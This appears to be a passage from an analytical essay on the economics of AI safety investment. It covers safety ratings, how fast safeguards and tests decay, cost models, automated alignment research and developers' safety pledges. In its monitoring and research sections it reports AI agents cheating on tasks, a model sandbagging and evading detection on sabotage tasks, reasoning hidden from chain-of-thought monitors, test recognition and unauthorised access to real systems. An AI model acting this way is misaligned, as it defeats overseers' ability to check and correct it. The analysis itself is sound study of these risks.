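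The first steps of the argument are plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their practices after the July incidents. But the argument assumes that all safety work hides problems, when a lot of it finds them. Anthropic, for example, found its three incidents because it looked for them. A good test can also warn of a problem before anyone gets hurt. And relying on accidents works only if people draw the right lesson from them. A company could respond to a public embarrassment by fixing only the embarrassing behaviour, which is the kind of safety the market was already most likely to pay for.

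Ordinary product quality has a milder form of the same feedback. If a car never breaks down, its owner may skip maintenance. But the next car is not much more dangerous than the last, so relearning a forgotten lesson does less harm than it would with AI.

### What safety ratings can observe

Published ratings could help buyers notice neglect. In the earlier table, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% cuts the required premium from 10 to 2. Two recent sets of ratings are meant to make neglect easier to notice, one by grading companies and the other by testing models.

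The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven experts read public documents, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey, and the institute averages the experts' grades. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

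The Future of Life Institute's summary shows separate grades for current harms, which customers are likely to encounter, and existential safety, meaning preparation for loss of control and similar catastrophes. The best grade was a B− for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, on which six of the nine companies got an F. No company did better on existential safety than on current harms. We would expect this pattern if competition mainly rewards safety that customers notice, but it is not proof, because reviewers may simply judge companies more harshly on a problem that nobody has solved.

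The index is based mostly on what companies disclose in writing. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part in the survey for the first time in the previous edition. The grades also don't always separate a company's own effort from the effect of regulation. For example, the institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to China's regulations. Evidence collection for the July edition ended on 3 June, before anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's grade, including its first place for risk assessment, doesn't take the attack into account.

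The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, tests the models themselves. By December 2026, Gray Swan had published reports on 78 models, using 17 benchmarks whose questions it keeps private so that developers can't train on them. In a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Customers can use differences this large to choose between models.

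A single ranking would be misleading, though. Google DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 models best resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on the best of these models succeeded within 15 tries 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A business that lets an agent read its email would care about prompt injection, while one that uses an agent to write software might care more about cheating.

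Low scores also don't mean that a safeguard will hold. Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt gets GPT-6.2 Astra to help with chemical weapons at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would succeed at least once about half the time. They aren't independent, but iAfrica reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. It could do so for hazards that it measures and buyers care about. It covers only released models, so it doesn't measure how well a company secures its weights or how safe its internal-only systems are. Neither set of ratings measures how much a developer invests in safety. A developer that improves its scores by moving staff away from unmeasured safety work might not be any safer overall.

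Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could observe more. But in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) finds many open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

### Aviation, medicines and food

The best counterargument is that other industries have faced most of these problems and still become very safe. Passengers can't inspect an aircraft's maintenance records, and fatal crashes are so rare that an airline's record is weak evidence of how careful it is. A crash can also put people off flying with any airline. Patients know even less about what is in a pill. Yet airlines and drug companies spend heavily on safety, and a reputation for it is very valuable to them.

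Regulation, liability and brands all contribute to product safety. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft design before passengers fly in it, and investigators publish the causes of crashes. A drug company has to show in trials that a medicine works and is acceptably safe, and it keeps monitoring side effects after approval because some are too rare to appear in a trial. Food companies face inspections and recalls, and supermarkets check their suppliers because unsafe food would damage their own reputation. Courts can make companies in all these industries compensate victims, including people who never bought the product.

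These institutions make the reputation condition easier to satisfy. In Shapiro's model, a minimum standard limits how far a firm can cut quality, so cheating saves less and an honest firm needs a smaller premium. Suppose a developer could save 10 by neglecting safety, customers have only a 10% chance of noticing, and the developer therefore needs a premium of 10. If the law then requires safety work that costs 6, neglect saves only 4. If published inspections also raise the chance of detection to 50%, the premium needed falls to 0.8, which customers might well pay.

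Panzar and Savage qualify this result. When changes in cost lead some firms to cheat, a higher minimum standard can raise or lower the price of high-quality products, so its effect on honest firms' customers is an empirical question. One of their examples is the restaurant trade, where hygiene rules coexist with many bad restaurants.

Supporters of markets and supporters of regulation can both cite these industries as evidence. Firms in them compete on safety as they do on quality, but they began to do so only after laws made safety visible and made firms pay for failures. If AI developers faced similar laws, the rarity of failures and the difficulty of observing safety would be much weaker objections to relying on reputation. Losses larger than a developer's net worth would still be a problem, because the developer couldn't pay for them in full.

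Another difficulty is that AI models change faster than aircraft or medicines. A certified aircraft needs fresh approval for any significant design change, and a medicine stays the same from one prescription to the next. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026 and Claude Haiku 5.5 nine days later, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. An approval system as slow as aviation's would still be reviewing models that their developers had already replaced.

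## How fast safety decays and what it costs to keep up

If developers replace their models every few weeks, approving one model is useful only to the extent that the safety work behind it also protects the next. Nobody appears to have measured directly how much of that work carries over, or how fast the cost of safety work rises between generations. In the simple model, faster decay and higher costs both lead a developer to invest less. The available evidence is indirect and varies by type of safety work.

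### How long tests last

The closest thing to a measured decay rate comes from tests of general ability. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks for language models. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, Δ, with the statistical uncertainty in that gap, *SE*:

saturation = e^(−(Δ/*SE*)²)

The index is 1 if the top models tie and 0.37 if the gap between them equals the uncertainty. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation. These highly saturated benchmarks made up 42.9% of the benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old.

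These shares imply rough decay rates if we assume that every benchmark starts out informative and saturates at a constant rate. The rate is at least 0.28 a year for the younger group and at most 0.16 for the older group, so no single rate fits both. Newer tests may saturate faster. The sample may also favour durable old tests, because a benchmark taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them.

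The difference between the age groups was not statistically significant. Changing the index's settings also moved more than half of the benchmarks into a different saturation category, although their ranking changed little. The safest conclusion is that a test can stop distinguishing between the leading models within two years.

A saturated test may still be useful. If every leading model refuses every dangerous request in a set, a developer can keep using the set to check that the next model does too. Saturation is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous abilities. Once every model passes such a test, a developer can no longer use it to show that a model is too weak to cause harm, and must use a harder test or rely on safeguards.

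Larger benchmarks tended to be less saturated, and so did expert-written benchmarks compared with others of similar age. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that tests saturate because developers repeatedly optimise models against them, though their data cannot prove it. If they are right, developers partly control δ, because a test lasts longer if they do not train models to pass it.

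### Monitors that become less informative

Training can also make a monitor less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* that reading a model's chain of thought is an effective way to spot flawed reasoning. But if developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, it can learn to mislead the monitor.

Changes in design can have a similar effect. Fortune reports that, because of its looped design, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning outside natural language, where people cannot read it. OpenAI researchers accused The Information, which broke the story, of causing undue alarm, and said the company had limited its use of the technique.

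OpenAI found in September 2026 that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. In the trials, when told to, the model could hide that it was deliberately doing poorly on a test and could sometimes escape detection on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, so the problem may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

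In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. However, a developer that loses a monitor also becomes less sure of its other safety gains. If the system that raises the flags relies partly on the chain of thought, weaker monitoring could explain some of the drop.

Models that can tell when they are being tested cause similar uncertainty. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour that undermines human control, including test recognition, as a major practical challenge to safety testing. Its more than 100 contributors include staff of leading developers. The report calls for evaluations that still work when a model knows it is taking one.

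A safety test can also miss a problem because it never covered it, rather than because the test has decayed. After its models gained unauthorised access to real systems, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such severe misalignment. If the audits had never covered that behaviour, the company had overestimated its safety stock rather than lost any of it. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Counting every newly discovered gap as decay would overstate δ.

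### Safeguards after release

Safeguards against misuse seem to be improving from one model to the next. The usual evidence is the falling attack success rates in the *International AI Safety Report*, which come from developers' own tests of each model shortly after its release. These tests show that newer models start out better protected than older ones did, but they provide little information about how that protection changes over time. Measuring δ would require testing the same model again months later.

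Even if a closed model's safeguards never fail, they do much less to keep a dangerous ability out of reach once an open-weight model has the same ability. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and remove many of its safeguards. The *Singapore Consensus* puts the best open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models.

In the simple model, a safeguard that protected fully for 12 months and then not at all would be worth about as much as one that decayed at a rate of 0.95 a year. If it protected for only three months, the equivalent rate would be almost 4. Both rates are above the report's earlier examples of 0.2 and 0.7. They apply only to the public benefit of preventing misuse, since a closed model's safeguards can still protect its developer's reputation and customers.

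Protection can also fall when a developer changes the software around a model. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, changes to memory, tools or workflows can weaken safe behaviour found in earlier tests. The survey also warns that a system's own tests can favour a revised version that does worse on protected tests. A developer that measures decay only by counting new models would miss these losses.

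The safety case by Clymer and colleagues illustrates how little anyone knows about these rates. Its hypothetical developer must show that risk will stay below a limit for the next month, the time the developer would need to fix a failing safeguard. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in. A real developer would need to know how quickly its safeguards can fail and be repaired.

### What survives a new generation

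Filtering dangerous material out of training data may be among the most durable protections. The *Singapore Consensus* describes it as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open model after release. A developer can also reuse its filters on the next model's data, though it may need to extend them as new dangers appear.

Training methods can last too. In the study of automated alignment research discussed below, methods that worked on small models still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning declined across its successive released models, and suspects that updated training environments were responsible. If so, the company could reuse part of that investment from one model to the next.

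But *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), which compared four generations of Google's Gemma models, found that safety sometimes worsened from one generation to the next and that attacks that worked on one generation rarely worked on another. It ran too few trials to establish statistical significance.

Methods and data generally seem to outlast tests and monitors, so the earlier example with two decay rates is probably more accurate than a single δ.

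### When capability outpaces safety

Even if old safety work kept all its value, each new generation could still cost more to protect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, models this directly. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety, *X*ₛ, and performance, *X*ₚ. It then gets

*p* = *BX*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *AX*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*)

Here *p* is performance, and *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 4 to 1 mean an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work.

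The other three numbers are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a developer uses 1% more computing power for safety, *s* rises by about *α*%. If it uses 1% more for performance, *p* rises by about *β*%. But each 1% rise in performance lowers *s* by about *θ*%, so *θ* is positive if more capable systems are harder to make safe and negative if better performance helps safety.

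Doubling both budgets multiplies *s* by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, this raises *s* by 19% if *θ* is 0.5 and lowers it by 16% if *θ* is 1.5. An 80% chance of avoiding disaster would become 83% in the first case and 77% in the second. In the second case, a developer could therefore double its safety budget, keep the same share of spending on safety, and still build a more dangerous system.

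When the developer doubles its performance budget, it has to multiply its safety budget by 2^(*θβ*/*α*) to keep *s* steady. The last column below is for a developer that initially uses 10% of its computing power for safety and then doubles its performance budget five times.

| *θ* | Effect on *s* of doubling both budgets | Safety budget needed for each doubling of performance budget | Safety share after five doublings |
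|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +19% | 1.4 times as large | 2% |
| 1 | None | 2 times as large | 10% |
| 1.5 | −16% | 2.8 times as large | 39% |

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the cost of developing a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. As a rough illustration, if performance budgets grew at that rate, the safety budget would have to grow 1.9-fold a year at a *θ* of 0.5, and 6.5-fold at 1.5. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that revenue from leading models grew to more than five times its earlier level in a year. Revenue growth at that rate would easily cover the 1.9-fold increase but might not cover the 6.5-fold one.

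This comparison uses revenue as a stand-in for what developers have at stake, and neither growth rate is likely to last. Still, rising safety costs don't have to reduce effort if a developer's business grows faster. With *α* equal to *β*, the break-even *θ* for these growth rates is about 1.3.

Nobody knows whether the real *θ* is above or below that. Jensen and colleagues cite several studies of how performance grows with computing power, but acknowledge far less research on safety. Common safety tests may not help much. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) cites evidence that scores on them often rise with general capability, even when developers have used no technique that specifically reduces risk. A study based on such tests could find a low or negative *θ* only because its safety scores were also measuring capability.

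OpenAI's experience with Astra doesn't show whether *θ* is positive or negative. Astra resists attacks better than its predecessor but is harder to monitor, so *θ* could be negative for one kind of safety and positive for another. However, part of the improvement came from new safety training. To find *θ*, researchers would have to compare models that differ in performance but receive the same amount of safety work.

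The model also has no time dimension, which makes it harder to separate decay from rising costs. Suppose a developer spends the same amount on safety for two successive models and the second turns out less safe. Old safeguards may have stopped working, or new ones may have become more expensive. Either would appear as a positive *θ* in Jensen and colleagues' equation, even though developers need more durable methods to address decay and cheaper ones to address rising costs.

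### The price of computing power

The elasticities also determine whether dearer computing power makes systems safer. Jensen and colleagues study a race in which each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone. When two developers are identical, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely only if

*θ* > *α*/*β*

When *α* and *β* are equal, the limit is 1. A higher price makes both developers buy less computing power. If each halved both of its budgets, *s* would rise by 19% at a *θ* of 1.5, because the drop in performance would help safety more than the drop in safety work would hurt it. At a *θ* of 0.5, *s* would fall by 16%. The researchers checked the rule by computing equilibria for many sets of numbers, but they did not prove it.

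Subsidising one developer can raise or lower safety, depending on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy leaves rivals barely able to compete, so the developer can stop worrying about the race and make its system very safe. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety by putting the developers under more pressure. When *θ* is moderately high, subsidising the more productive developer is better than helping the one behind, because a wider gap leaves the leader freer to spend on safety.

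This argument for a very large subsidy assumes that the winner's prize doesn't grow with its performance. A developer that valued performance for its own sake might use the cheap computing power to go faster. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the research, concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising. It suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, since they would reward safety directly.

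### Safety research done by AI

AI could slow the rise in costs by doing some of the safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study for Anthropic. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information.

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a model for about 30 minutes, using a single processor. The agents could build on one another's results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and a separate AI monitor checked their code before each trial.

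The researchers scored each method by the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. If a model started at 60% and training raised it to 80%, the method had closed half the gap. They combined these fractions across several benchmarks using an average that falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, and tested the best ones on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

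According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten problems. The best methods also beat the untrained models on the unseen benchmarks, and the improvement carried over to larger models. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents found a better method than the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average.

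This comparison is unfair to the humans, who submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, and the human proposals 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they pay a human researcher. Five agents working for 6.4 hours each would cost about $130, while eight hours of one researcher's time would cost $1,200. The $4 covers running the AI model, but not the processors for the training trials or the human work of choosing and checking benchmarks.

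These savings affect only part of the cost of safety. Suppose finding training methods accounts for half of a developer's safety costs, and AI makes that half free. The investment cost *c* would fall from 10 to 5, and in the simple model investment would double. But if *c* then grew by 20% a year, as in the earlier example, it would be back at 10 in less than four years. To offset this growth for longer, automation would have to keep making safety work cheaper with each generation.

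The fixes may also have reduced capability more than the headline result suggests. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten problems, by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points for five of them. The fixes still passed the researchers' check because each drop was within the margin of error, but chance would rarely lower all ten scores. A developer that accepted these methods might save on research but end up with a less useful product.

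In a more realistic test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. It used about 2,400 training examples, and Anthropic calls the result roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. That figure appears to compare amounts of training data, not money. It also doesn't measure how much more work the remaining seven points would take.

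Other work suggests the same. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the company's agents outperformed human researchers in an earlier project on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. All these studies come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so independent replication would be valuable.

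Automated researchers also need supervision. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agents retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. A more capable agent might hide cheating better. The *Singapore Consensus* warns that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight. Checking the automated researchers would then become another part of the safety stock that needs upkeep.

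AI also speeds up capability research, which is the harder problem. If it made both kinds of research twice as productive, doubling *A* and *B* in Jensen and colleagues' model, *s* would fall by 29% when *θ* is 1.5. Safety research would have to become 2.8 times as productive to keep *s* from falling.

Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Agents also can't work on a failure that has no test. Cheap automated research is therefore most likely to hold down the cost of fixing known problems, while the cost of finding new ones keeps rising.

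### What developers report spending

The figures that companies have published show parts of the cost, but they don't add up to a safety budget.

| Who reports it | What the company reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | How many staff already did safety work, and how much of the new work concerns safety |
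| Chen and colleagues | About $4 an hour for an automated researcher and $150 for a human | Processors, benchmarks and the total number of hours |
| OpenAI | A "significant compute cost" for monitoring Astra's use of tools | The amount of computing power |
| OpenAI | Many Astra training and testing jobs paused until they met stricter security rules | The number of jobs and the value of the lost time |

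As the last row shows, delay can be a large part of the burden of investing in safety. In August 2026, OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to its more secure systems first, so other work had to wait longer. That delay would not appear in a safety budget, but a developer worried about its rivals might care about it more than the cost of the security itself.

All these figures come from the companies or from researchers working with them. Percentages without a definition of safety work, or without a source that anyone can check, are not a good substitute. Readers can also mistake an assumption for data, even in a well-documented paper. For example, the 5% of a lab's computing power that Gan's scenario gives to safety research is a starting assumption of the model, not a measurement of any company.

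### Measurements that would settle the dispute

To measure decay over time, a developer could keep one model and its safeguards unchanged and have a new red team test them every few months with the latest methods. Any loss of protection would come from better attacks, since nothing else had changed. The developer could then put the same safeguards on its next model and have one team test both models at the same time. The difference in results would show how much less protection the safeguards gave the new model.

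To measure how *c* grows, a developer would need to record the staff time, computing power and delay needed to bring each new model to the same level of protection. Total spending would not be a good enough measure, because it also depends on how much safety the developer buys. Outside evaluators would have to check the protection and agree on what counts as safety work.

To estimate *α*, *β* and *θ*, researchers could train models of several sizes, with several safety budgets for each size. They would need measures of safety that don't automatically improve with general capability. They could also repeat Anthropic's experiment with each generation of models and compare the savings in safety research with those in capability research. Small models would be cheaper to test, but the results might not hold for the largest ones, where the dispute matters most.

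Developers could afford to keep up if safeguards lasted and the cost of protecting each generation of models grew more slowly than revenue. The dispute would then mainly be about whether they had a good enough reason to do so. But if safeguards wore out quickly and their cost grew faster than revenue, even a developer with loyal, safety-minded customers would eventually have to slow down or accept more risk.

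## Whether developers' safety promises hold

A developer whose safety work falls behind its models' capabilities may already have promised how it will respond. Some companies have pledged to delay dangerous models, and some to let outsiders inspect them. The view that rivals will restrain each other depends on developers keeping such promises. Supporters of binding rules expect developers to abandon their promises once a competitor pulls ahead.

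### Fixed plans and fresh decisions

In an open-loop equilibrium, developers can commit themselves. Each fixes its whole investment plan at the start, and none could do better with a different plan, given the others' plans. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, developers can't commit, so each decides afresh at every date based only on the current state, such as the size of the safety stock. Its decision rule must be its best choice from every possible state, including states it never expects to reach.

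Parties building up a shared good may contribute less when they cannot commit to future contributions. Fershtman and Nitzan showed this in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* (1991), where contributors add to a common stock over time and can see its total. A contributor without a fixed plan knows that if it gives less now, the stock will be lower later and the others will give more. It therefore free-rides on their future contributions as well as their present ones.

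Suppose two AI developers contribute to a shared stock of safety, *K*, such as published methods and tests. Each gets *K* − 0.05*K*² a year from it, so another unit is worth 1 − 0.1*K* a year to each of them, and nothing once the stock reaches 10. Contributing *x* units a year costs *x*²/2, and the discount rate *r* is 0.1. If each developer commits to its own plan, the stock settles where

(*r* + δ)*x* = 1 − 0.1*K*

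The left side is the yearly cost of keeping one more unit in the stock, and the right side is what that unit earns the developer. The two developers' contributions together replace what wears out, so each contributes *x* = δ*K*/2. With δ at 0.2, the stock settles at 7.7. If the developers choose jointly, they count the benefit to both, which doubles the right side and raises the stock to 8.7.

Now suppose the developers choose their contributions anew at every date, and each one's contribution falls by a fixed amount for each unit added to the stock of safety. In equilibrium, each unit that one developer adds leads the other to contribute about 0.12 less a year. The first developer therefore invests as if its unit wore out at a rate of 0.32 a year instead of 0.2, and the stock settles at 7.1.

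| Steady shared stock | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides afresh | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Each commits to its own plan | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| Both choose jointly | 8.7 | 4.2 |

At the faster decay rate, the other developer's response shrinks to about 0.06 a year, which is very small compared with a δ of 0.7. Committing to separate plans raises the stock by only 5%, compared with 9% when decay is slow. Agreeing on a joint level raises it by 67%, compared with 23% when decay is slow. The joint gain is larger because a stock that decays quickly stays far below 10, and at that level another unit is still worth a lot to both developers.

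If safety wears out fast, a developer's promise to follow a plan that already suits it is worth little. A promise to do more is valuable but tempting to break. The next table gives the developers' yearly payoffs, with A's first, when δ is 0.7 and the stock of safety has settled. A developer that keeps the agreement contributes its share of the joint plan, while one that breaks it contributes whatever suits it best.

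| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 2.24, 2.24 | 1.68, 2.39 |
| A breaks it | 2.39, 1.68 | 1.80, 1.80 |

Each developer does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. The table understates the gain from breaking it, because a developer that cuts its contribution still benefits from the larger stock for a while.

Deciding afresh can work better than committing to a plan. Dockner and Nishimura, in *Private Investment of a Public Project?*, note that Wirl found nonlinear decision rules for Fershtman and Nitzan's game that leave everyone better off than the linear ones. In their own model, the stock depreciates and the cost per unit is constant. Contributors who commit to plans give nothing, because a unit costs each of them more than it earns them. Contributors who can see the stock and respond to it can sustain the efficient level.

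For example, suppose a unit of the safety stock costs a developer 0.3 a year in interest and wear but earns it only 0.2. If its rival follows a rule of contributing 0.1 more a year for every unit in the stock, the developer breaks even on the unit. Each developer's contributions then encourage the other to contribute more rather than less. But this equilibrium looks fragile, because each developer breaks even whatever it contributes and so has no reason to prefer following the rule. Developers would also need to know the size of the stock, which nobody can yet measure.

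### Agreements with and without penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study whether developers can solve the problem by signing agreements. They use the race from *To regulate or not*, in which unsafe work is faster but risks a setback that wipes out the developer's gains. Before the race, two developers can agree to work safely. Either may refuse without penalty, but if one signs and then breaks the agreement, its rival or an outside institution may punish it.

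In the paper's main example, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, and the winner of a race of about 100 rounds gets a prize of 10,000. If the risk of a setback is 60%, then by the paper's formulas two safe developers get an average of 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones get 31 each. If only one is unsafe, it gets 61 and its safe rival gets less than 1.

The most successful signers in the model also work unsafely when the other developer refuses to sign. A refuser therefore gets a payoff of 31 against them instead of 61, and would do better by signing and working safely. This conditional promise protects a developer against rivals that refuse to sign, but not against one that signs and cheats, which would still get 61 if nobody punished it.

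In the model, the penalty slows the cheater, for instance from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5, but it also slows the honest developer that imposes it. If the honest developer slows from 1 to 0.7, it can still overtake the cheater. If it loses a full unit of speed, it stops while the cheater keeps moving.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When the risk of a setback is moderately high, the most common type becomes developers that sign a safety commitment, work safely and punish cheats. Some cheats survive when punishing them greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff. Penalties from an outside institution work about as well, but smaller penalties are less effective. When the risk is low, most developers refuse to sign and work fast. Han and colleagues count this as a good outcome, though the model's payoffs again leave out harm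 to the public.

This is hard to apply to AI companies because they lack an easy way to penalize each other. OpenAI can't simply slow Anthropic down if Anthropic breaks its word. Han and colleagues suggest punishing cheaters through contracts that a court could enforce or through damage to their public reputation. So far, AI developers have relied almost entirely on reputation.

### Policies that allow for rivals

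The clearest case of a developer weakening a safety promise because of competition came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to delay dangerous development. Under the new pledge, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in a post by Mark on the Effective Altruism Forum.

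The change in wording was public, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the new condition because it depends on what the company believes about its own lead. Anthropic faced no legal or contractual penalty for the change, and there is little sign that it suffered commercially. In November, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

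An earlier revision had no obvious connection to rivals. In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time its models reached the third level of its safety scale, it would define the fourth, ASL-4, including the test results that would serve as warning signs. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without those detailed warning signs for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had superseded the original policy, and that the current one did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The main list of changes on its website didn't mention that the commitment had been removed, so readers had to open a linked document that marked the edits to find out.

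OpenAI's framework has a clause that lets it relax its safety requirements if a rival releases first, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an article on a pseudonymous site. This resembles the successful strategy in Han and colleagues' model, because OpenAI warns rivals in advance that it won't stay cautious alone. But in the model both sides know whether an agreement is in force. OpenAI writes its own thresholds, runs its own tests and judges its own compliance, so rivals have to trust its account of when the exception applies. If every developer had such a clause, a single reckless release could also free all the others from their promises.

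These cases may be part of a wider pattern. In July 2026 an outside review found that leading AI companies had backed away from some of their safety protocols, as reported in Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers have also held back to their own disadvantage. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This was consistent with its standing promise to withhold models whose risks cross certain thresholds.

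Outsiders can easily check whether a company has halted a release, because customers know whether they have access to the model. Checking how the company uses the model internally is much harder. The halt also didn't take OpenAI out of the competition for long. By December, it had released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gray Swan had tested it.

A company's staff know more than any customer about what it has promised and what it is doing, and they can object, resign or talk to reporters. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios in November about dangerous unreleased models at the two companies. Some staff feared that their leaders would put profits before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold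 back "even when it costs us".

Staff also have some influence through recruitment. Amodei says that when people choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer that breaks a promise could lose recruits even if its customers don't care.

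Pausing training is a bigger sacrifice than shelving a finished model, because it delays all later work. OpenAI had already paused many Astra jobs in August for security reasons. At the end of November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks, which moved the start of its next model's pretraining to January. The company said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at flagging misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

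METR, the evaluator working inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

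Critics doubt that the public can tell whether developers keep their safety promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. The best evidence is in the share prospectus, where the company disclosed in October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. The prospectus is more credible than an essay because a false statement in it carries legal risk, but it doesn't oblige the company to wait until January.

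The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement can't show what investors thought of the delay. The shares closed 15.9% higher, but index funds had to buy the stock by that day's close, as Tech Trenches notes.

There is also little sign yet that rivals are responding in kind. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but this was before Amodei's announcement, so the releases aren't evidence that Google refused to reciprocate. On the day of the announcement, rivals proposed rules rather than delays of their own. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios report.

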